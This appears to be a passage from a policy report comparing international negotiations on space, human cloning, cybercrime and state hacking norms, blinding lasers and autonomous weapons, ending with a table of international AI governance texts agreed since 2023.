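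The treaty forbids placing such a weapon in orbit but not developing it on the ground, so Russia could work on one for years without clearly breaking the treaty. Porteous argues that modern satellites could approach others and scan them for nuclear material, so the remaining obstacles to inspection are mainly political. For example, the owner of the inspected satellite might mistake the approach for an attack.

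### The Moon Agreement

The Soviet Union proposed a separate treaty on the Moon in 1971, and negotiators did not reach a compromise until July 1979, according to Dula, a Houston lawyer who criticised the result. The General Assembly adopted the treaty that December without a vote.

Much of the Moon Agreement repeats the Outer Space Treaty, including the ban on military bases. According to NTI's *Moon Agreement*, the agreement also opens every installation on the Moon to other parties, without the condition of reciprocity. Its controversial provisions concerned property. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon but does not specify who owns what they dig up. The Moon Agreement called the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and provided for an international regime to manage mining and share the benefits fairly.

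In Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*, a State Department aide insists that companies would "still be able to make a buck off the moon" under the treaty. Opponents replied that no company would invest without knowing the terms of the regime. American space enthusiasts campaigned against the treaty. A Senate source quoted by the National Space Society during Ronald Reagan's presidency said it was "not going anywhere", and the United States never signed it.

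The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force, but did not get them until 1984. It had only 17 parties in 2026, according to Fukushima (2026). The United States, Russia, China, India and Japan have all landed spacecraft on the Moon, but none of them has ratified the agreement. The Soviet Union proposed the treaty but never joined. In January 2023 Saudi Arabia announced its withdrawal, the first by any state from a UN space treaty, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*.

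Less than six months earlier, Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords, a nonbinding American text on how to behave on the Moon. Eight countries signed the Accords in October 2020, and Oman became the 61st in January 2026, according to the National Space Facilities Control and Test Center's *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026). The Accords restate much of the Outer Space Treaty but add that mining is not in itself a territorial claim. They also let operators announce "safety zones" around their sites, where others should avoid interfering. O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, argues that keeping anyone out of such a zone violates Article II of the treaty.

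The Artemis Accords contain no penalties, but governments that want to join the American Moon programme have a good reason to sign. China and Russia have not signed and are planning their own base. If mining begins, the countries doing it will probably follow the Accords or a Chinese equivalent rather than the Moon Agreement, the only treaty that deals with lunar resources in detail.

### A narrow ban or a total one

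In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. To clone a person in the same way, a laboratory would put the nucleus of one of that person's cells into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed and grow it into an embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then implant the embryo in a womb. In research cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it.

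By 2001 a few doctors and a religious sect had announced plans to produce cloned babies. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty banning only reproductive cloning, because no government defended the practice. In December the General Assembly set up a committee to consider such a treaty.

The United States, Costa Rica, the Vatican and others wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too, because they believed that destroying an embryo took a human life. They also argued that a partial ban would be hard to enforce, since somebody could implant an embryo that a laboratory had cloned legally. Britain, China, Belgium and others wanted to keep the research legal because it might lead to medical treatments.

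In autumn 2003, 45 countries sponsored a draft UN resolution for a total ban on human cloning, and 14 sponsored a rival draft. On 6 November Iran, on behalf of the Islamic countries, moved to postpone the subject for two years. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. France and Germany voted for it, and the United States voted against. The General Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but the two camps were no closer to agreement by the end of 2004 and agreed to work on a declaration instead.

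The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that considers research cloning compatible with both can therefore allow it. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Washington Times (2005) reported that another 36 countries were absent. Fewer than half of the UN's 191 members therefore voted for the declaration.

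By then the original partners had split, with Germany voting for the declaration and France against it. Spain had co-sponsored the total ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration after a change of government. Opponents had already argued after the committee vote in February that such a divided result gave the text little political weight, according to Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005).

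A ban on reproductive cloning would have required governments to give up about as little as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit did. But supporters of a ban on all human cloning had a reason to block it. Everyone agreed on banning reproductive cloning, and once a treaty had done so, they would have had to seek a separate ban on research cloning with much less chance of success. The space powers, by contrast, left conventional weapons out of their treaty and concluded it within a year. The Moon Agreement failed after its drafters added disputed provisions on property to rules that the space powers had already accepted.

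Besides its narrow scope, the Outer Space Treaty had the advantage of depending on far fewer governments. In the cloning talks, each camp had dozens of members, so neither could go ahead alone and expect the rest to follow.

### Did national laws make a treaty unnecessary?

Another explanation for the failure is that governments did not need a treaty because they could ban reproductive cloning at home. Germany had prohibited human cloning in 1990, Japan banned reproductive cloning in 2000, and Britain did so in 2001. Many other countries did the same, and nobody has proved that a cloned baby was born.

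But Germany already had its law when it proposed the treaty. A national ban cannot stop a doctor from moving to a country without one, but a treaty could have reduced the number of such countries. The United States had no federal ban to rely on if the treaty failed. The House of Representatives passed a total ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate, divided over research cloning, did not pass one.

National laws therefore help to explain why the failure did little harm, but not why the talks failed. The difficulty of cloning probably also limited the harm. When Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by Dolly's method, in 2018, only two babies survived from 79 implanted embryos. Few doctors would take that risk with a human pregnancy, even where cloning was legal.

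The Council of Europe had meanwhile adopted a narrow but binding ban. Its protocol opened for signature in January 1998, less than a year after the announcement about Dolly, and entered into force in March 2001. It forbids creating a human being who is genetically identical to another, but lets each country define "human being". The Netherlands declared on signing that the term meant only people who had been born, which left research cloning outside the ban. Only countries that had joined the Council's convention on biomedicine could join the protocol, and that convention was one which Germany found too permissive and Britain too strict.

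## The UN: voluntary cyber norms and a cybercrime treaty

As with human cloning, the Council of Europe had a binding treaty on computer crime long before the UN did. The UN General Assembly adopted its own cybercrime treaty in December 2024, but too few countries have ratified it for it to take effect. The UN's only rules on hacking by governments are voluntary norms, most of which date from 2015.

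| | State conduct | Cybercrime: Council of Europe | Cybercrime: UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voluntary text | Experts' report of 2010; 11 norms in 2015 | Recommendation, September 1989 | General Assembly resolution, December 2000 |
| Binding rule | None | Budapest Convention, opened November 2001, in force July 2004 | UN Convention against Cybercrime, opened October 2025, not in force |
| States covered | All UN members, through a consensus resolution | 82 | 96 signatories, of which three have ratified |
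| Means of enforcement | Accusations, criminal charges and sanctions by individual governments | National police and courts; a committee of the parties reviews their laws | National police and courts; a conference of the parties once in force |
| When a major power refused or left | Russia and China opposed a 2017 text on international law; the 2015 norms survived | Russia and China never joined; the others went ahead | The United States has not signed; the EU, Britain and Canada have |

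### Eleven norms

Russia put information security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998. From 2004 the Assembly handed the subject to a series of small Groups of Governmental Experts, which worked by consensus. The fourth group, with experts from 20 countries including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms in June 2015.

Most of the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) are about cooperation between governments, such as reporting software flaws or helping a country whose power grid is under attack. Only three are about restraint: a government should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for unlawful cyber operations, harm another country's emergency response teams, or intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. The United States proposed the last two, according to the Council on Foreign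 Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*.

The next group, which had 25 members, was supposed to explain how international law applies to cyber operations, but it broke up in June 2017 without a report. The draft referred to the right of self-defence, the law of war and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, such as hacking back, that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act. Russia, China and Cuba opposed this part of the draft, according to CCDCOE's *Back to Square One?*.

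Cuba argued that the text would treat malicious hacking as an armed attack and make war in cyberspace seem legitimate. The American delegate, Michele Markoff, replied in an *Explanation of Position* (2017) that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to think they could act in cyberspace without limits. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) calls the objections political, since hardly any international lawyer doubts that the three bodies of law apply. But it also notes that Cuba would have less use for a right to respond, because it is less able than richer countries to identify who attacked it. The dispute was largely about enforcement. Countermeasures are one of the few ways to punish a state for hacking, and the countries best equipped to use them wanted the UN to endorse them.

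### One norm and five attacks

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the experts' report. On the same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Governments have since accused each other of many more attacks on critical infrastructure:

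| Attack | Effect | Accused state | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | Power cuts lasting hours | Russia | EU sanctions and US charges against six officers, 2020 |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Ransomware disrupted about a third of health service trusts in England | North Korea | US charges and sanctions, 2018; EU sanctions, 2020 |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Data-wiping software spread from Ukraine and did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide | Russia | As for the 2015 power cuts |
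| Iranian petrol stations, October 2021 | Payments failed at about 4,300 stations | Israel and the United States, accused by Iran's civil defence chief | None made public |
| Albanian government services, July 2022 | Online public services shut down | Iran | Albania broke off diplomatic relations; US sanctions |

None of the accused governments has accepted responsibility, and most could dispute that the norm covered their case. Governments generally read the norms as rules for peacetime, so Russia could argue that they didn't apply in 2015, when it was already backing separatists in eastern Ukraine. WannaCry spread indiscriminately, so North Korea might not have meant to hit hospitals. The norm also applies only to acts "contrary to its obligations under international law", and governments still disagree about what those obligations are. Only 37 states have published a position on the subject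 (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). The Albanian case is the clearest breach, because the two countries were at peace and the attackers evidently meant to shut the services down.

The norm also leaves out preparation for an attack. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside some US energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years, so that China could disrupt those networks in a future conflict. China denied it. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid for a similar purpose. Neither operation would break the norm until somebody used the access to cause damage.

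The norm may have prevented some attacks, since no one can count those that governments decided against, but the record since 2015 gives little sign that it did. Individual governments imposed the sanctions and brought the charges, and they could have done so without the norm. These measures harmed Russia and North Korea far less than the attacks harmed their victims.

### A permanent forum without a treaty

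After the breakdown in 2017, the General Assembly set up two groups on the same subject. The United States sponsored another group of experts, and Russia sponsored an open-ended working group that any UN member could join. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 11 norms. A second working group, which ran until July 2025, set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact in a crisis.

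Russia, Iran and their allies used that second group to press for a binding treaty (Global Partners Digital, 2025), but they didn't get one. The chair also dropped a reference to protecting civilians from cyber operations in war. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* reaffirmed the norms and the general applicability of international law, much as the experts had done ten years earlier.

The group did agree to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. The Mechanism will work in five-year cycles, and its first two specialist groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* predicts that it will concentrate on applying the existing norms, partly because any member can still block a decision. Members can also exclude outside organisations without giving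 a reason. They kept out 50 of the first 92 applicants, many of them researchers or companies that run the networks under discussion.

At the July session Russia again called for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Western governments suspect that Russia wants to use a treaty to control what people publish online, a suspicion that also helped split the ITU in 2012. They also doubt that anyone could verify compliance, since a government can hire criminals to hack for it and deny any connection.

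### The Budapest Convention and Russia's alternative

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in November 2001. Parties must outlaw hacking, computer fraud and child sexual abuse images, give their police powers to preserve and intercept data, and help each other collect electronic evidence. The convention needed only five ratifications to take effect, and did so in July 2004. Countries outside Europe can join if the existing parties agree, and the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria have joined.

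Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* reports that Russia helped draft the Convention but became the only Council of Europe member never to sign it. Russian representatives objected to an article on cross-border data access, which they saw as a threat to sovereignty. A former Council of Europe official who worked on the Convention says they misread it.

In 2016 Russia presented a rival draft at a security conference in St Petersburg, and in 2017 it took a draft to the UN. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the EU countries voted against, mostly because they thought the Budapest Convention was enough and feared that a new treaty would help governments censor the internet.

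They took part in the talks anyway and narrowed the text. Russia had wanted to include offences such as extremism and subversion, but the final list covers hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Much of the wording follows the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024.

### Signatures and ratifications

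In October 2025, 72 states, including Russia, China, Britain and France, signed the treaty at a ceremony in Hanoi, as did the EU. Germany signed in June 2026 and Canada in July, and another 13 countries, including India, Indonesia and the Netherlands, signed within four days in September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The treaty closes for signature on 31 December 2026.

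Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that 96 countries, including two-thirds of the EU's members, had signed the convention by 4 December. The United States had not signed. It joined the consensus in 2024 but had doubts about how other governments would use the treaty.

Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the cybercrime treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The EU's ratification will not count towards the 40. An earlier UN treaty on organised crime also needed 40 and got them in less than three years, so the slow start does not mean that the cybercrime treaty has failed. Russia initiated the treaty, and its government plans to send it to parliament by the end of 2026, but with reservations to parts of it.

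Governments can ratify the cybercrime treaty and still opt out of parts of it, as the first three to ratify have done. Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law and national values, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. All three refused to let other parties take disputes over the treaty to the International Court of Justice.

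### Why only the crime talks produced a treaty

The cybercrime treaty requires governments to act against hackers, fraudsters and other third parties, whom most governments want to catch anyway. To follow the norms, governments have to give up operations that their own armies and spies find useful.

Parties to the cybercrime treaty also get help with their own investigations in return. Suppose Indonesian police trace a fraud to an email account with a French company, and both countries have ratified. Indonesia can ask a 24-hour French contact point to have the data preserved before the company deletes it. After Indonesia sends a formal request, France obtains the data under its own law and gives the Indonesian police evidence they can use in court. If France refuses or stalls, Indonesia knows, and can be less helpful the next time France needs evidence. It is harder for a government that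 gives up attacking power grids to check whether its rivals have done the same.

But the difference between regulating third parties and regulating states does not fully explain the outcomes. Russia and its allies have asked for binding rules on states too, although Russia's record makes it hard to know how seriously to take the proposal. The cloning talks failed even though they concerned private conduct, as the cybercrime treaty does.

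The voting rules also helped the cybercrime talks. A simple majority could start them, and the negotiating committee could adopt text by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran called a vote on deleting a clause against using the treaty to suppress human rights, and lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Under a consensus rule like the Global Mechanism's, Iran could have blocked the text until the other states removed the clause.

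AI developers don't fit neatly on either side. They are private companies that a government can regulate, but many governments want them, unlike fraud gangs, to succeed.

### Can a treaty be worse than none?

Human rights groups and technology companies opposed the treaty, and an industry group that includes Microsoft and Meta called it a "surveillance treaty". Their main objection is its scope. Governments can use it to request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, as well as of the crimes it lists. Thai law, for example, punishes insulting the king with up to 15 years in prison. Thailand has signed the treaty, so once it ratifies, its police could use it to request a critic's emails.

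Critics also worry that security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws, could be prosecuted. The treaty lets a country limit the crime of hacking to cases with dishonest intent, as Azerbaijan has done, but does not require it to.

Supporters answer that a government can refuse such a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has good reason to think the other government wants to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Another article requires parties to make their surveillance powers proportionate and subject to safeguards such as judicial review, but leaves much of the detail to national law.

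They also point to countries that need help with investigations now. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urge their government to ratify before cross-border criminal syndicates outpace the law.

The Budapest Convention contains many of the powers that critics dislike in the UN treaty, and it lets parties request electronic evidence of any crime, however minor. The more important difference is that Budapest's existing parties decide whom to invite, whereas any state can join the UN treaty.

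The right to refuse should protect the Thai critic if the emails are in France and French officials recognise that the request is aimed at a critic. It offers no protection if the emails are in a country whose government is happy to help. Two such governments could already share evidence without a treaty, so the strongest objection to the treaty may be its effect within countries. It obliges every party to have wide powers to search and intercept data, including parties whose courts rarely refuse the police. People in those countries might well be better off without the treaty, but it clearly helps fraud victims whose police cannot otherwise get evidence from abroad.

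### Proposals for a protocol

Russia and China already want to add crimes in a supplementary protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes their drafts. Russia's covers extremism, public disorder, offences about historical content and the criminal use of AI. China's would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI, and could make advertising, payment and technical firms liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services.

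The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone writes new offences. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the treaty is technologically neutral, so it already covers fraud committed with AI.

Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate a protocol to the cybercrime treaty. Even if they agree on a text, the treaty's parties cannot consider adopting it until at least 60 states have joined. Governments have not yet agreed how far human rights groups may take part in the meetings that will oversee the treaty.

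## The UN: laser weapons banned, autonomous weapons still under negotiation

The negotiators of the cybercrime treaty could outvote Iran, but the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide only by consensus. Governments concluded the CCW at a UN conference in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. Its specific rules are in separate protocols, and each country chooses at least two to accept. In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, but they have not agreed on a binding rule. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions gave up on the CCW and wrote their own treaties.

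| | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voluntary text | None; Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986 | 11 guiding principles, 2019 | UN call to stop exports, December 1993 | Oslo declaration, February 2007 |
| Binding rule | CCW Protocol IV, October 1995, in force July 1998 | None | Mine Ban Treaty, signed December 1997, in force March 1999 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, signed December 2008, in force August 2010 |
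| States covered | About 110 | None | About 160 | About 110 |
| Means of enforcement | Each country's military law; no inspections | None | National criminal law; yearly reports; deadlines for destroying stocks | As for landmines |
| When a major power refused or left | The United States dropped its opposition weeks before the ban | The United States and Russia prevented treaty negotiations in 2026 | The United States, Russia and China never joined; five European countries have left | The same three never joined; Lithuania has left |

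### A weapon that armies could spare

By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a few were developing lasers that could damage eyes. From 1989 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, brought together eye doctors, laser specialists and lawyers to study the effects. It argued that these weapons would cause needless suffering, because many bullet wounds heal but doctors cannot repair a burned retina. American military lawyers had taken the opposite view, arguing that blinding an enemy cannot be worse than lawfully killing him.

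The United States changed its policy on blinding lasers in 1995. In May Human Rights Watch published details of several American laser programmes. A Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes, so American troops could expect to face such weapons. On 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and announced support for an international ban. The army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in October. On 13 October the CCW parties adopted the ban in Vienna as Protocol IV. It took effect in July 1998, but the United States did not accept it until 2009.

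The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. It defines blindness as seriously disabling and incurable loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. Accidentally blinding an enemy gunner with a tank's rangefinder does not break the rule, although armies must take feasible precautions against such accidents. Lasers that dazzle people temporarily or destroy cameras and gunsights remain legal. The protocol forbids using or transferring blinding lasers, but not developing or storing them.

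The protocol therefore let armies keep nearly every laser they wanted. No army is known to have used a laser weapon designed to blind since then, but this is only modest evidence that the protocol works, because armies can disable enemy soldiers with bullets and shells instead.

The parties had come to Vienna mainly to tighten their rules on landmines, but they failed to do so. Armies owned millions of mines and had plans that depended on them. A revised mine protocol, adopted in May 1996, restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. Under the same consensus rule, the same governments had been able to ban laser weapons, which few of them needed.

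### From guiding principles to a rolling text

In 2013 a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and that November the CCW parties agreed to hold their first meeting on the subject the following May. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed its 11 guiding principles. Among these principles are that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that governments should check whether a new weapon is lawful. Another is that people should not attribute human characteristics to the technology. None of the principles prohibits a weapon or sets a specific limit on its use.

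In 2023 the parties gave the group until the end of 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair drafted these elements in a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. In September 2025 the group was still rewriting the first part, which describes what an autonomous weapon is. The draft would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves much room for argument over how closely a person must supervise an attack.

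Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 46 states at the end of 2025, another 26 in March 2026 and four more in September, for a total of 76. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members, but negotiations require consensus. The group adopted its final report on 4 September, after the United States and Russia had weakened it considerably.

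The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which is linked to Automated Decision Research, puts the number of states in favour of a binding agreement higher, at 130. This figure is based on general statements, some years old, and includes countries outside the CCW.

The General Assembly took up the subject in 2023. Its First Committee, in which every UN member can vote on disarmament, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since:

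| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Countries voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The texts have become more demanding. The first mainly asked the UN secretary-general for a report, while the latest, passed on 29 October 2026, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States voted for the first two under President Biden and against the next two under President Trump.

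### What the main governments want

The United States prefers voluntary norms and wants each country to control its own weapons under the existing laws of war. It opposed a new treaty under Biden too. Russia also argues that existing law is enough, and has said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

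Israel maintains that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. A ban could also cover weapons it already has, such as the Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that circles over an area and attacks radar transmitters without an operator choosing each one. India considers a binding treaty premature and has opposed moving the talks out of the CCW.

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle since 2018, but it defined them very narrowly. To count, a weapon had to be lethal and indiscriminate, act without human involvement throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, and learn to do things its makers did not expect. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China would give up about as little under this ban as it did under the laser ban.

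Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Most supporters want to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest, for example by restricting where and for how long they may operate. They disagree about which weapons to ban. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, would ban any system that targets people and any whose effects humans cannot adequately predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

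### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate was about to expire when the CCW parties met in Geneva on 16 November for a review conference, held about every five years. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of its committees, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The seven leading supporters wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. A coalition of 50 states that included France, Germany and Italy had backed a similar plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

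The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It had been expected to object to letting observers such as the EU speak.

Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed. Løvold writes from the pro-treaty side, but the account of events is detailed and fits the agency reports of the outcome.

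| Time | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
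| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate" | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By the 2:00 draft, the majority had given up its demand that the result be legally binding, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference adopted the final version before dawn on 21 November.

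The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The parties will make that choice after the drafting is finished, again by consensus. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, expects the group to work out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which governments can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

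The Swiss government called the agreement a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The agreement goes only slightly further than the 2023 mandate. The experts may now write an instrument instead of elements of one, but the United States or Russia can still block it at the end of 2028 or at any meeting before then.

Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than blinding lasers mainly because armies want them. Russia and Ukraine constantly jam each other's drones, so a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is very useful to both. Autonomy is also difficult to define. A blinding laser is a particular device, but a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and inspectors might not notice the difference. Even governments that accept human control can mean different things by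 it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, but that need not mean a person approves each target.

### Leaving the CCW

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged governments to "take the issue elsewhere". Supporters of a landmine ban had done this in October 1996, five months after the CCW adopted a weak protocol on mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Only governments that wanted a ban were full participants in the negotiations, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean border, the others refused and it withdrew.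 In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty.

Norway used the same method with cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which lie unexploded and kill civilians later. In November 2006, the CCW parties declined to negotiate a ban. Norway opened its own talks three months later, and 107 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

Both treaties are stricter than the laser protocol. They ban production and storage as well as use, and they set deadlines for destroying stocks and clearing contaminated land. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined either.

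The two approaches can also conflict. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. It might have bound Russia, China and India to some restrictions, but about 50 countries, most of them supporters of the 2008 treaty, rejected it because it would have made newer cluster munitions look acceptable. The weak 1996 mine protocol, by contrast, does bind the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

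### Did the treaties change non-members' conduct?

Non-members did change their conduct for a while, particularly on landmines. More than 50 countries had produced anti-personnel mines before the treaty, compared with about a dozen in the early 2020s, and open trade in them almost ended. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The United States used hardly any anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and its last manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016.

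It is hard to know how much of this the treaties caused. Congress halted American mine exports in 1992, five years before the landmine treaty, and casualties also fell because wars ended in places such as Angola. The campaigns that produced the treaties were already pressuring governments and companies. The treaties probably helped by making the weapons disreputable, which deterred banks, manufacturers and generals.

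That effect weakened when a large war made the weapons valuable again. Russia has used both kinds extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from 2023 and approved a shipment of anti-personnel mines in November 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty. Recorded casualties had risen above 6,000 by 2024.

Some members have also left. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and did not want to give up a weapon that Russia would use against them. Ukraine cannot formally leave during a war, so in July 2025 it said it was suspending the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

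A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem from the start. Countries that feel threatened by Russia would hesitate to join unless Russia did. Countries that stayed out would also be harder to shame than those outside the landmine treaty, because doctors and journalists can identify a landmine injury but usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target of a drone strike.

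Supporters could also go to the General Assembly, where a majority vote started the cybercrime talks. A majority there also opened negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries adopted in July 2017 but no nuclear-armed country has joined. The 163 governments that voted in favour in October 2026 would be more than enough for a majority, but they voted for negotiations inside the CCW, and some may not want a treaty without the main military powers. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until the end of 2028.

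## What these forums have agreed on AI since 2023

Governments have agreed on far more texts about civilian AI than about autonomous weapons, and in much less time, but nothing the five forums have produced legally obliges a state to make AI safer. The binding rules come from the EU, which passed the AI Act, and the Council of Europe, whose treaty is not yet in force.

In the table below, a duty is testable if an outsider could show that someone had broken it. For example, a promise to publish the results of a particular safety test before each release is testable, but a promise to promote trustworthy AI is not.

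| Text | Applies to | Operative words | After a breach | Testable safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Developers that choose to follow it | "Take appropriate measures" | No penalty | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies, 16 of them from the start | Publish a safety framework; set risk limits and stay below them | No penalty | Yes, but each company sets its own limits |
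| UN resolution on AI, August 2025 | All UN members | Creates a scientific panel and a dialogue | Not applicable | None |
| G7 Evian statement, June 2026 | G7 ministers and officials | "Ask", "encourage" | No penalty | None |
| Agreement on China's AI organisation, July 2026 | 29 countries | Sets up an organisation | Not applicable | None reported |
| G20 Carolina Principles, September 2026 | The G20 members that met in Chapel Hill | "Aim to" | No penalty | None |
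| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; alerts about serious incidents | No penalty | Partly, for the alerts |
| US–China summit, November 2026 | The two governments | Spoken statements | No penalty | None |

### The Hiroshima code

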